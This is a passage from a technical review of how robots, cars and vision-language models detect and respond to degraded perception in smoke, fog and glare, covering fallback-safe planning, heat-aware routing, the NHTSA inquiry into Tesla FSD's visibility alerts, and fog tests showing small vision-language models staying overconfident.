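Gradual changes can work better than a switch between two modes. *CAP* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that relies less on vision as its depth data get worse. On platforms, gaps and hurdles, its success rate fell smoothly as the data worsened, while the success rate of a version with a hard switch to blind walking dropped abruptly at the switch, because no robot can cross a gap reliably without detecting it. On stairs, which the robot can climb blind, the switching version did worse than one that always walked blind.

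A robot can also move to regain information. *PA-SaR* (2026), a planning method for teams of search robots, gives every cell of the map a confidence between 0 and 1. Each observation closes a share of the remaining gap to 1, and the share depends on scan quality. Each step without an observation subtracts a fixed amount. If the share is 0.5, two observations raise the confidence from 0 to 0.75. If the fixed amount is 0.05, ten steps out of view then lower it to 0.25.

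In smoke the share should be much smaller. At 0.1, two observations give a confidence of only 0.19, so the robot would have to look again, from closer or from another angle. This approach depends on a good estimate of scan quality. If the software rates a smoky scan as good, it will record high confidence in a corridor the robot has never observed.

*Heuristic Satisficing Inferential Decision Making in Human and Robot Active Perception* (2023) examines how to search in fog, where planning far ahead is nearly impossible. In simulation, a robot that switched between simple search strategies found and classified every target in time, and travelled less than robots that kept to one strategy. Some of these simulations represented fog only as a shorter sensing range, so their robots had no false obstacles to deal with.

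### Taking a route where perception works

A robot that can predict where its perception will fail can avoid those places. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) describes a route planner built on the failure predictor that Rabiee and Biswas had developed for stereo cameras. The planner's map consists of places connected by stretches of path, each with an expected travel time and a probability of failure. The planner chooses the route with the lowest expected time, including time spent recovering from failures.

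Suppose recovering from a failure takes 600 seconds. A 60-second route with a 10% risk of failure has an expected time of 60 + 0.1 × 600 = 120 seconds. A 90-second route with a 1% risk has an expected time of 96 seconds, so the planner chooses the 90-second route.

The probabilities start low and change as the robot drives. The failure predictor marks the parts of each camera image where the depth is probably wrong. Two other networks estimate whether these errors will make the robot fail, for example by colliding or getting stuck in front of an obstacle that isn't there. One examines all the marked parts together, and the other examines them one by one. The planner accepts a predicted failure only if both networks support it.

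The software uses Bayes' rule to combine the networks' predictions from repeated drives. If the initial probability of failure is 1% and the networks predict 70% on the first drive, the estimate becomes 70%. A second prediction of 70% raises it to 99.8%. This calculation treats the second prediction as independent evidence, so if the same harmless reflection misled the networks both times, the planner would wrongly close a usable route.

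Rabiee and colleagues compared this planner with one that learns only from counting its own failures on each stretch.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with failure prediction | Completed with failure counts | Serious failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of 60 square metres | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5, against 3 of 5 |
| Floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9, against 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 of 15, against 9 of 15 |

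The planner that counts failures can avoid a place only after the robot has crashed or got stuck there, so it is a poor choice for a robot that enters a burning building once. Failure prediction worked in new places because the networks had learned what difficult scenes look like rather than where they are. A single network that predicted failures directly from whole images did about as well in familiar places but much worse in a new one.

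The networks correctly predicted more than 70% of each type of failure, and most of their mistakes involved causes that looked very different from the training examples. The tests included plain and reflective surfaces but no smoke.

There may also be no other route. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes tests in a corridor 2.5 metres wide, where conditions such as strong infrared light made a wheeled robot misjudge its own movement. One rival method couldn't be tested there because it surrounds each trouble spot with an exclusion zone 0.75 to 2.5 metres in radius, which left no way through.

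### Asking for help

When no route looks safe, the robot can ask a person. Suppose that a crash has a penalty of 50, a stop 1 and a question 0.2, and that the operator always answers correctly. If the danger is real with probability p, continuing has an expected penalty of 50p and stopping has a penalty of 1. Asking has an expected penalty of 0.2 + p, because the robot still has to stop if the danger is real. Asking is therefore the best choice when p is between about 0.4% and 80%.

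This wide range depends on the operator giving a competent answer. An operator who sees only the same grey camera image can't judge the danger any better than the robot can, so the robot should also send radar or thermal data. The robot may also lose its connection, as the team at the German chemical plant found when it tried to fly a drone inside the building. But a remote operator of a halted robot has time to think, unlike a driver who has to take over a moving car.

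### Keeping a retreat or a safe stop within reach

A robot that retreats the way it came can use the map it made while its sensors still worked. However, it has to follow that map with whatever sensors are left, and the fire may have spread since. If only the inertial sensor is left, the robot's position estimate may drift far enough within a minute to make it miss a door.

A robot can make sure that a retreat or a safe stop stays possible before anything fails. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, developed a method for this. In model predictive control (MPC), a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their version makes two plans each time:

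1. The normal plan pursues the task and uses the full perception system.
2. The fallback plan uses only measurements that the team assumes will stay accurate, such as the speed. It has to end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without the failed perception. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state.
3. Both plans must begin with the same action. If the monitor raises an alarm after that action, the rest of the fallback plan is still valid and the machine follows it.

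In one simulation, a drone lost its vision during a landing, broke off the approach and flew up into open space. A drone whose planner assumed that perception would always work crashed. In another, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down and kept a landing site on the near side within reach until it had found a plan for crossing, then switched to a site on the far side. A drone that looked for a landing site only after perception failed came down on the road.

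The main test used a simulated aircraft that steered down a runway by camera and braked to a stop if an alarm went off. Its network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the test also included rain, snow and darkness. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. With the permitted risk set to 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that braked would otherwise have done so.

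The calibration runs had the same mix of weather as the test, and the guarantee weakens if the conditions differ. The method also depends on the fallback measurements staying accurate. That is a reasonable assumption for an aircraft's speed on a runway but less so for an inertial sensor in a fire, where heat can shift its zero point.

Landing is a safe fallback only in the right place. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) discusses the example of a drone that lands on a burning roof. Its software, FORTRESS, looks for landing sites during normal flight, when there is time. A vision-language model takes about 6 seconds to mark places in the camera image that match a description such as an empty flat roof, and the software stores their coordinates. Another model lists likely dangers, such as high temperature, and a much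 faster text model checks the surroundings for them. After an alarm, the drone needed about 1.3 seconds to plan a path.

Stored sites are useful in smoke because the robot chose them while it could still see. But on data from a legged robot in a room under construction, the check for dangers was 66%, 73% or 90% accurate, depending on the text model. A robot that is lost in smoke also cannot use stored coordinates, and in the drone flights a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position.

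### Planning around heat

Near a fire, the safest path also depends on where the heat is. Wagner, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots*, added heat to the map of a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot. A thermal camera measures surface temperatures, and stereo cameras add the distance. The software takes the largest cluster of points above 100 °C as the fire and estimates the fire's power P from its size, with an assumed flame temperature of 1,200 °C. It then calculates the radiation at a distance r:

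q = 0.35P / (4πr²)

The factor 0.35 is the share of the fire's power given off as radiation. By default, the robot may not enter places where q exceeds 2.5 kilowatts per square metre. Below that limit, the route planner penalises hotter places more heavily, and walls shield the places behind them from the heat.

The robot walked straight over the propane burner when it was off and detoured around it when it was on. The detour became wider when the team raised the safety margin. When a wall stood in front of the fire, the robot took the shorter path along the sheltered side.

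To check the estimates, the team placed half a litre of water 45 centimetres from the centre of the fire and measured how fast it warmed. The radiation came to 6.4 kilowatts per square metre, while the software had estimated 10.8. The software therefore set the safe distance at 0.93 metres instead of 0.71, which was farther than necessary. Because radiation falls with the square of the distance, overestimating the heat by almost 70% increased the safe distance by only about 30%.

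The method accounts only for radiation from a single fire, so it would miss a corridor full of hot air. It also relies on stereo cameras and lidar to map the shape of the surroundings, and both would fail in dense smoke.

Slowing down and stopping also expose a robot to more heat. Wagner, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Fire as a Service*, describe a fire simulator for robots that adds up the radiation over time into a thermal dose. For a robot that passes a small fire in a straight line, the total dose is

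D = πqb / v

where b is the closest distance and q the radiation there. A robot that passes at 0.93 metres with q = 2.5 receives about 15 kilojoules per square metre at 0.5 metres a second and about 49 at 0.15 metres a second. If it stops at the closest point, it receives as much in 6 seconds as it would have received from the whole pass at the higher speed.

### Why stopping can be dangerous in rescue work

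The 2% limit assumes that a stop costs little. In a burning building, a stop can be expensive in at least three ways.

If the robot may burn where it stands, stopping is as bad as crashing. The ratio of the harm from stopping to the harm from crashing is then 1, so continuing is better unless a crash is certain.

A stopped robot may block an exit. If a crew has to climb over it, or people are coming down the stairs towards it, stopping could easily be ten times as harmful, which raises the limit from 2% to 20%. The harm depends largely on the robot's size, because a crew might carry a robot dog out of a stairwell but not a machine that weighs a ton.

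It may also leave a victim unfound. Let W be the cost of abandoning the search. A crash ends the search too, so W belongs on both sides of the rule:

p < (cost of stopping + W) / (cost of a crash + W)

With costs of 1 and 50, the limit is 2% when W is 0, as it might be if another robot can take over. The limit rises to 51% when W is 50 and 95% when W is 1,000. The more the search matters, the more risk the robot should accept, because it fails to reach the victim whether it stops or crashes. But if a crash could hurt someone, for example if a heavy robot might drive into a person it can't detect, the cost of a crash also becomes very large. Creeping forward is then probably better than stopping or driving on at normal speed.

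The drone and the aircraft in the fallback simulations always had a safe place to land or stop. A rescue robot would need a recovery set that excludes hot places, stairs and doorways. It would also have to look for acceptable places on its way in and store them, much as FORTRESS stores landing sites.

### False alarms and resuming

A monitor can cause more loss through the stops it triggers than it prevents in accidents. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of good data, and every missed fault leads to a crash. The table compares three policies over 1,000 decisions, counting each stop as a loss of 1 and each crash as a loss of 50.

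| Decisions with a real fault | Never stop | Always stop | Stop at every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 1,000 | 635 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 111 |

The monitor is well worth having when faults are common, but when they are rare the robot would do better to ignore it, because about 100 unnecessary stops outweigh the one crash they are meant to prevent. Slowing down at an alarm instead of stopping changes this result. If slowing down carries a tenth of the penalty of a stop and prevents crashes equally well, the total penalty for rare faults drops from 111 to 20.

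False alarms also disrupt a robot less if it checks them while keeping its fallbacks within reach. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called AESOP that does this. A fast detector compares descriptions of the scene with those from earlier, uneventful operation. If it finds an anomaly, a large language model judges whether the anomaly is dangerous. Meanwhile, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach every fallback, which usually makes it slow down. If the model judges the anomaly harmless, the robot carries on.

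In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone always reached the fallback chosen by a language model when its planner allowed for the model's response time. It reached the fallback in only 23% of cases when the planner ignored that time, and in 15% when it planned a path only after the alarm. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, the most accurate model in the study's text-only tests, took almost 19 seconds on average to answer over the internet. At the simulated speed of 2.5 metres a second, the drone would fly 47 metres in that time. That model also dismissed 11% of the dangerous anomalies. Smoke would handicap it further, because it judges a text description of what the camera sees.

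Robots also need a rule for returning to normal operation. Fallback-safe MPC has none, so one false alarm ends the mission. Tsai's robot slows down when more than 40% of pixels are unreliable and speeds up again as soon as the share falls below 40%, so it could switch back and forth between speeds. Two thresholds would prevent this, for example slowing down above 40% and speeding up only below 20%. Tsai's map already uses two thresholds for obstacles, marking a cell as occupied above a probability of 0.7 and free again only below 0.5.

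Engineers can also require several good readings in a row. If a monitor misses 20% of bad readings, and its misses are independent, the chance that it passes five bad ones in a row is about 0.03%. But if it misses a certain kind of smoke every time, five readings are no better than one, so it is safer to require agreement from a different sensor, such as radar.

A stopped robot's view hardly changes, so if a monitor mistakes a plain white wall for smoke, it will keep doing so for as long as the robot stands in front of it. The robot then has to turn or creep forward to get a different view, provided another sensor shows there is room.

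## Warning a human in time

A monitor that hands a problem to a person helps only if the person still has time to act. After fog or glare appears, the system must recognise it and issue an alert, and the person must understand the alert and respond. A delay at any step leaves less time for the later steps, so a correct alert can still come too late.

Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour) enters fog 200 metres before a stationary lorry, which its cameras can't detect. The software takes 3 seconds to recognise the fog and 1 second to issue an alert, and the driver takes 2 seconds to understand the alert and brake. By then the car has covered 150 metres. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared it needs another 52 metres to stop, so it just fails. A second more or less makes a large difference:

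| Delay before the driver brakes | Distance left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 75 m | Stops 23 m short |
| 6 s | 50 m | Hits the lorry at 5 m/s |
| 7 s | 25 m | Hits the lorry at 18 m/s |
| 8 s | 0 m | Hits the lorry at 25 m/s |

The car can gain time by slowing down while it waits for the driver. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the moment the software detects the fog, then after the same 6-second delay it is 59 metres from the lorry and moving at 19 metres per second. It then stops 29 metres short of the lorry.

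The usual miss rate counts an alert as a success even if it comes too late to help. If a monitor raises an alert before nine of ten crashes, its miss rate is 10%. But if six of those alerts come within a second of the impact, only three drivers had a real chance to respond, so the miss rate that matters for warning drivers is 70%.

After a handover, the driver looks through the same fog as the cameras and may not see the lorry either, but an early alert gives them a reason to slow down.

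### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD can drive the car along a route, but it is a partial automation system, so the driver has to supervise it continuously.

NHTSA opened a case covering about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) cites four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. That crash involved a 2021 Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

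Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that on 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) extends the case to about 3.2 million vehicles and counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency had alleged in 2024 that FSD failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. In 2026 it alleged more specifically that FSD's degradation detection system, which judges whether the cameras still work well enough, failed to detect the problem and warn the driver.

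In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system again did not detect the impairment or gave an alert too late. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These findings are about particular crashes. NHTSA says the data raise a concern that the monitor has a general fault, both as first deployed and as later updated. The agency has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect, and it was still gathering information as of its latest known document in the case, from August 2026.

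The public summaries also don't separate the crashes in which the monitor missed the glare or dust from those in which it alerted the driver too late. A monitor that misses glare may need more training data or another sensor, while one that detects glare but alerts the driver too late may need only a different threshold.

Nine crashes are also not enough to calculate a crash rate. That would require the distance people drove with FSD in poor visibility, and a comparison with ordinary driving in the same conditions. The count may be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

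### The update and the missing radar

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This does not mean it would have prevented those three, since an earlier alert might still have come too late. Tesla apparently found no likely effect in the other six. In March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

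Tesla introduced the degradation detection system as part of its move from cameras and radar to cameras alone, which began in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post from the time in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the change. He wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), and argued that people drive with eyes and brains.

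The argument about noise has some support from robotics. In AF-RLIO's snow test, always adding radar to lidar made the position estimate worse. Radar also measures direction poorly, so it could confuse a car in the lane with a sign beside the road. But the AF-RLIO tests support using radar selectively rather than leaving it out.

Musk later accepted part of this point. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he wrote that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no such radar existed at the time. He still said that adding ordinary radar would make the car less safe. Electrek, which is critical of Tesla, replies that high-resolution radar is now widespread.

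Radar could also help reveal when a camera has failed, a use that an argument about signal and noise leaves out. Even a radar too coarse to steer by can contradict a camera that detects an empty road, as Peynot's radar contradicted a laser scanner in dust. A car with only cameras has to judge from the images themselves whether they are bad, and the same fog affects all its cameras.

Tesla has also tried to improve the cameras. NHTSA notes that in April 2025 the company described a "direct photon-counting" capability, which it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this works as described, it would deal with one of the three conditions in the case. It would probably help less in thick fog or dust, which block most of the light from an object before it reaches the lens.

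### The questions of July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, contains 24 requests, and one of them breaks the handover into its intervals. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, the agency wants to know how long the system takes

- from the moment the fog or glare comes into view to recognising it
- from recognising it to deciding whether to stay engaged
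- from first detecting it to alerting the driver
- from the alert to disengaging.

It also asks whether the car brakes or steers before it disengages. For every crash, it requests the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. An investigator could use these figures to tell whether the monitor missed the poor visibility or detected it too late.

NHTSA has also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and for any studies of how this affected drivers. A driver who isn't looking at the screen will miss a silent message, so the change may well have slowed drivers' responses. Tesla could have had a good reason for it, such as too many unnecessary alarms.

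NHTSA also asks Tesla what it changed after April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the braking they cause, and whether the changes made the monitor miss more real cases. Drivers complain about needless braking, but on the day the letter went out, the agency closed a separate inquiry, begun in 2022, into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). This suggests that false alarms in those cars did less harm than misses may have done in fog, but drivers can still learn to distrust a car that often brakes for no reason.

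The letter also requests the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data for two versions of the monitor, along with the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. These counts would be easier to interpret beside the intervals, because an alert half a second before a crash may count as a correct alarm.

One request names an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek expects it to contain evidence that radar detects what cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title, since the contents are not public.

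### How attentive the driver is

Tesla's manuals require drivers to pay attention at all times, and its website states that FSD does not make the car autonomous. If drivers always watched the road, a late alert would matter much less, because they would often see the fog before the software recognised it. The dispute depends largely on whether drivers do watch the road and whether Tesla encourages them to.

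NHTSA had already told Tesla that some of its public messages could encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much. In the July letter, NHTSA lists 15 statements and asks, among other things, whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a driver asked about texting with FSD on, and Musk answered "yes", depending on the surrounding traffic. A Tesla video showed drivers dancing and moving the seat back until the steering wheel was out of reach.

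Such messages matter for the last interval in the chain, the time the driver takes to respond. In the example of the lorry, a driver who watches the road and brakes after 2 seconds hits it at 5 metres a second. A driver who first has to put down a phone and look up needs 4 seconds, and hits the lorry without braking. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research on reaction times and on how the activities it permits affect a driver's ability to intervene. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

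Tesla also argues that FSD is far safer than a human driver. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading. Even if the analysis were sound, a system that reduces crashes overall could still warn drivers too late in fog, where an inexpensive improvement to the alert might save lives.

The agency set 12 August 2026 as the deadline for Tesla's answers. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended it to 23 September for eight requests, including those about the radar document, the individual crashes and the list of driver alerts. The requests about the handover intervals and the change from red to yellow kept the August date. There appears to have been no public reply, recall or closure of the case by early December.

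The public may never see the most useful answers. Tesla requested confidentiality for all of one 2025 response, so no public version exists (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025)). In March 2026 it also requested confidential treatment of data on eight incidents (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026)).

### Firefighters and robot operators

A firefighter with a thermal camera, or an operator watching a robot's map, often gets no alert when perception fails. The display keeps showing a picture, and the person has to work out that it is wrong.

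Thermal images make it hard to warn someone in time because their errors look like ordinary objects. Window glass blocks long-wave infrared radiation and reflects some of it, so a firefighter facing a glass door may see their own reflection as a warm human shape and miss a casualty behind the glass. A person who fades from the image when a flame enters the view may seem to have moved away.

An empty display is easy to misread too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a casualty is in a room, and software that marks people in thermal images misses 20% of them in good conditions. If it marks nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to about 2%. If heat and wet surfaces raise the miss rate to 75%, the empty display looks the same, but the chance is still nearly 8%, so the firefighter has learned little.

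Training may make this worse. A crew that has practised only in the cool smoke from a smoke machine has probably learned to trust the camera more than it should in a real fire.

Fused displays have a further problem, because the software resolves disagreements between the sensors before the operator sees the result. Fritsche's lidar and radar fusion deleted a hedge as if it were fog. An operator who saw only the cleaned map would have thought the space was clear and might have driven into the hedge. Torchalla's radar map of a foggy corridor likewise left out an open door.

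More processing can also hide uncertainty. *Integrating Deep Learning and Augmented Reality to Enhance Situational Awareness* (Bhattarai, 2021) describes a system that recognises doors, windows, ladders, people and fire in thermal video. It also writes a sentence describing the scene, plans a path to safety, and sends the results to an augmented-reality display for the firefighter. Bhattarai makes a good case for such help, since firefighters make decisions under great stress and with impaired senses. But a poor raw thermal image looks murky, whereas a sentence such as "a door on the left" reads the same whether the image was clear or nearly blank.

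### Putting doubt on the display

The captioning network in Bhattarai's system produces a probability with each sentence, which a display could show as a confidence score. The score would help only if it stayed calibrated in smoke, and networks tuned on clear images often become miscalibrated there.

A coarser display may be less misleading. Starr's fusion method already keeps evidence for "unknown" apart from evidence for "free", so a map could show occupied space as solid, free space as clear and unknown space as hatched. The room in the example above would be hatched instead of empty, and the crew would know that they still had to search it by hand. But if hatching covered most of the map most of the time, people would stop paying attention to it.

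An operator also needs to know how old the picture is. Some thermal cameras repeat their last image while they recalibrate, and a weak radio link can freeze a video stream. A robot moving at 1 metre a second is 2 metres past the point where it captured a 2-second-old image. A timer that counts up from the last new frame would reveal an old image without needing a model of smoke.

The wording of an alert affects how quickly a person can respond. An operator who sees "Lidar degraded" has to remember what the lidar was for. "Map from radar only, doors may be missing" also gives the consequence, so the operator can look for the door on the thermal camera.

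The alert should also reach more than one person. In Bhattarai's analysis of past fire responses, communication problems were among the factors most often associated with failure. The incident commander usually makes the final decisions, so if a warning appears only inside one firefighter's mask, the commander may keep sending crews along a route that the software no longer rates as reliable.

Designers could test these warnings by showing firefighters recorded scenes in which the thermal image or map is sometimes wrong, giving half of them a display with the warnings, and measuring how often and how quickly each group rejects the wrong images and maps. Asking people whether they like the display wouldn't show whether the warnings work. The scenes should include plenty of accurate images and maps, because a display that made people doubt everything would also lead them to reject the wrong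 ones.

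## Vision-language models shown unclear images

Some of the robots in earlier sections use vision-language models to choose landing sites or interpret their surroundings. These models will answer a question about an image even if the image is uniformly grey, so the robot needs a way to tell whether the answer is reliable.

Token probabilities are one sign of how confident a vision-language model is in its answer. These models write text in small pieces called tokens, and they compute a probability for every possible token before choosing one. Suppose a model has to pick one of four options and gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.72, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling these four probabilities to add up to 1 gives A a probability of 0.90, which is the model's confidence in that answer. Engineers can calculate this number only if they have access to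 the model's probabilities, which companies may withhold. They can also ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, or add "I cannot tell" to the list of answers.

### A fog test measured in metres

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, compared all three signals on the same images. They took 1,000 photographs containing vehicles or other outdoor objects and estimated the distance to every pixel with a neural network. They then used Koschmieder's law to add fog at eight visibility ranges, starting at 250 metres and halving each time to 1.95 metres.

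In each photograph, a red box marked one object, and the model chose its name from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers drew the box after adding the fog, so it stayed visible. They also made each type of object about equally likely to appear as a right or a wrong option, which stops a model from scoring well by always naming common things. The five models were freely available and had 2 to 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so each could run on a single graphics card. Here are the results for one of them, Qwen3-VL-2B:

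| Visibility | Right answers | Token confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

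Across the five models, accuracy was halfway between its clear-air value and chance when visibility was 12.1 to 15.9 metres. The median distance in the scenes was 13.8 metres, so the models failed at about the point where much of a typical scene is no longer visible. The errors are therefore excusable, but the models should have been less confident. At 1.95 metres, every model was at or near chance, yet four of them had an average token confidence of 68% to 84% and a stated confidence of 61% to 100%. In fog and in a similar simulation of murky water, with visibility of 15.6 metres or less, three of the models had answers with at least 90% token confidence that were right only 45% to 50% of the time.

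Fauzan and Surya summarise this as a lag. They divide the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance by the visibility at which confidence has done the same. Token confidence never fell halfway for these four models, so the researchers could give only a minimum lag, a factor of 6.2. That is 12.1 metres, where one model's accuracy had fallen halfway, divided by 1.95 metres, the lowest visibility tested.

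The word "lag" may understate the problem. When the researchers showed the models a plain grey image, the same four had a token confidence of 69% to 84%, still above the halfway mark. Thicker fog would therefore probably never have brought their confidence below that mark.

Unlike the other four models, SmolVLM2 became less confident as its accuracy fell in the fog, with its token confidence dropping from 70% to 38%. It was underconfident in clear air, where it was right 85% of the time.

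Changing how the models were asked for their confidence did not help. One prompt told them to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure. With this prompt, Qwen3-VL-2B's average stated confidence in the thickest fog was 96%, but it was right on 22% of the images.

### What the option to decline reveals

The option to decline worked much better. When it was worded "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the four overconfident models chose it for 85% to 97% of questions at a visibility of 7.8 metres. In fog, the share of declined questions passed its halfway point slightly before accuracy did.

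This is consistent because token confidence has the weakness of softmax described earlier. A model shown a grey image can assign high probability to one of four objects if those are the only options, but a fifth option lets it assign probability elsewhere.

The wording of the option to decline greatly affected Qwen3-VL-2B, which declined 85% of questions at 7.8 metres when the option said the image was too unclear, but only 53% when it said "I don't know". Two other models were hardly affected. SmolVLM2 chose the "too unclear" option for 96% of the photographs without fog, so the option was useless for that model. The better models also lose correct answers by declining. Qwen3-VL-2B declined 18% of questions at 31 metres, where it would have been right 92% of the time.

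Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a car, gave a more worrying result. In the thickest fog the models answered "no" to nearly everything. "No" was the correct answer to half the questions, so accuracy was 50%, while the token confidence of the four overconfident models was 92% to 100%. The models almost never used the option to decline, even with the explicit reason. A rescue robot that asks such a model whether a shape in the smoke is a person might therefore get a confident "no" even when someone is there. It would be safer to ask what the shape is and include an option to say that the image is too unclear.

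### Why standard fog tests miss the failure

Most robustness tests grade fog from 1 to 5, following ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificial image corruptions. Fauzan and Surya converted these grades to metres by matching the contrast left in the images. The grades corresponded to median visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 metres. All five models stayed within 5 percentage points of their clear-air accuracy at every grade, so they would have appeared robust to fog in a test that stopped at grade 5.

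The conversion is rough. After the pilot, the researchers replaced the contrast measure they had planned to match because it did not fall steadily as the grades rose. The equivalent visibility of a single grade also varied between images by a factor of 6 to 8.

The distances in metres also depend on the estimated depth of each scene, which nobody checked. If every depth were too large by the same factor, every visibility would be too, but the ratio of 6.2 would not change. The fog was artificial and uniform, and two of the models were tested on only the first 600 and 400 images. No people took the test, so it does not show whether they would have done better in the same fog.

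### Token probability against a stated number

In the fog test, stated confidence was no better than token confidence at revealing that the images had become unreadable. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested which of the two better separates right answers from wrong ones among images of similar quality. He used 100 photographs of food, with four possible names for each dish, and degraded the photographs in six ways, such as blur, glare and low light, at three strengths each.

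Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 87% to 90% under every condition, whatever its accuracy. Under severe glare, it got 13 of the 100 photographs wrong, and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.91 with token probability and 0.69 with stated confidence. The gap was wider on undamaged photographs, at 0.92 against 0.49, but the model was right on 99% of them, so this comparison depends on a single wrong answer.

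Token confidence and stated confidence both failed as signals in the most severe low-light condition, where the photographs kept 15% of their brightness and had added noise. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while token confidence fell by 6 points and stated confidence by 3. The AUROC for token probability was 0.62, not clearly better than chance.

In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) then compared three versions of Qwen2-VL on the same kind of test. Two of them stored each parameter in 4 bits, a common way to fit a model onto a small computer. The table gives averages over all 19 conditions.

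| Version | Right answers | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, full precision | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Compression barely changed the small model's accuracy but made its token probability much less informative. An engineer who checked only accuracy before putting the compressed model on a robot would miss this. The larger model's token probabilities were much more informative, but the confidence number it stated was still a weak signal.

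Ferdous also tested whether a threshold set on clear photographs would still work on damaged ones. He set it so that each model answered questions about 90% of the clear photographs and declined the rest. In the worst low light, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 39% of the questions and got all of them right. Under severe glare, the compressed small model answered 65%, and its wrong answers covered 12% of all the photographs.

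The low-light result looks much more hopeful than the fog test, but the larger model was still right on 80% of the photographs in the worst low light, so most of them must have contained enough information to name the dish. In Fauzan and Surya's test, the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-2B's token probability fell from 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 metres to 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. Token probability therefore seems to work while some images are still readable and to fail once none are.

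The low-light figures are also less certain than they look. The full-precision small model was right on 22% of the darkest photographs in the first study and 60% in the second, although both studies used the same settings for darkness and noise. A difference in the prompts or in how the software scored the answers may explain the gap.

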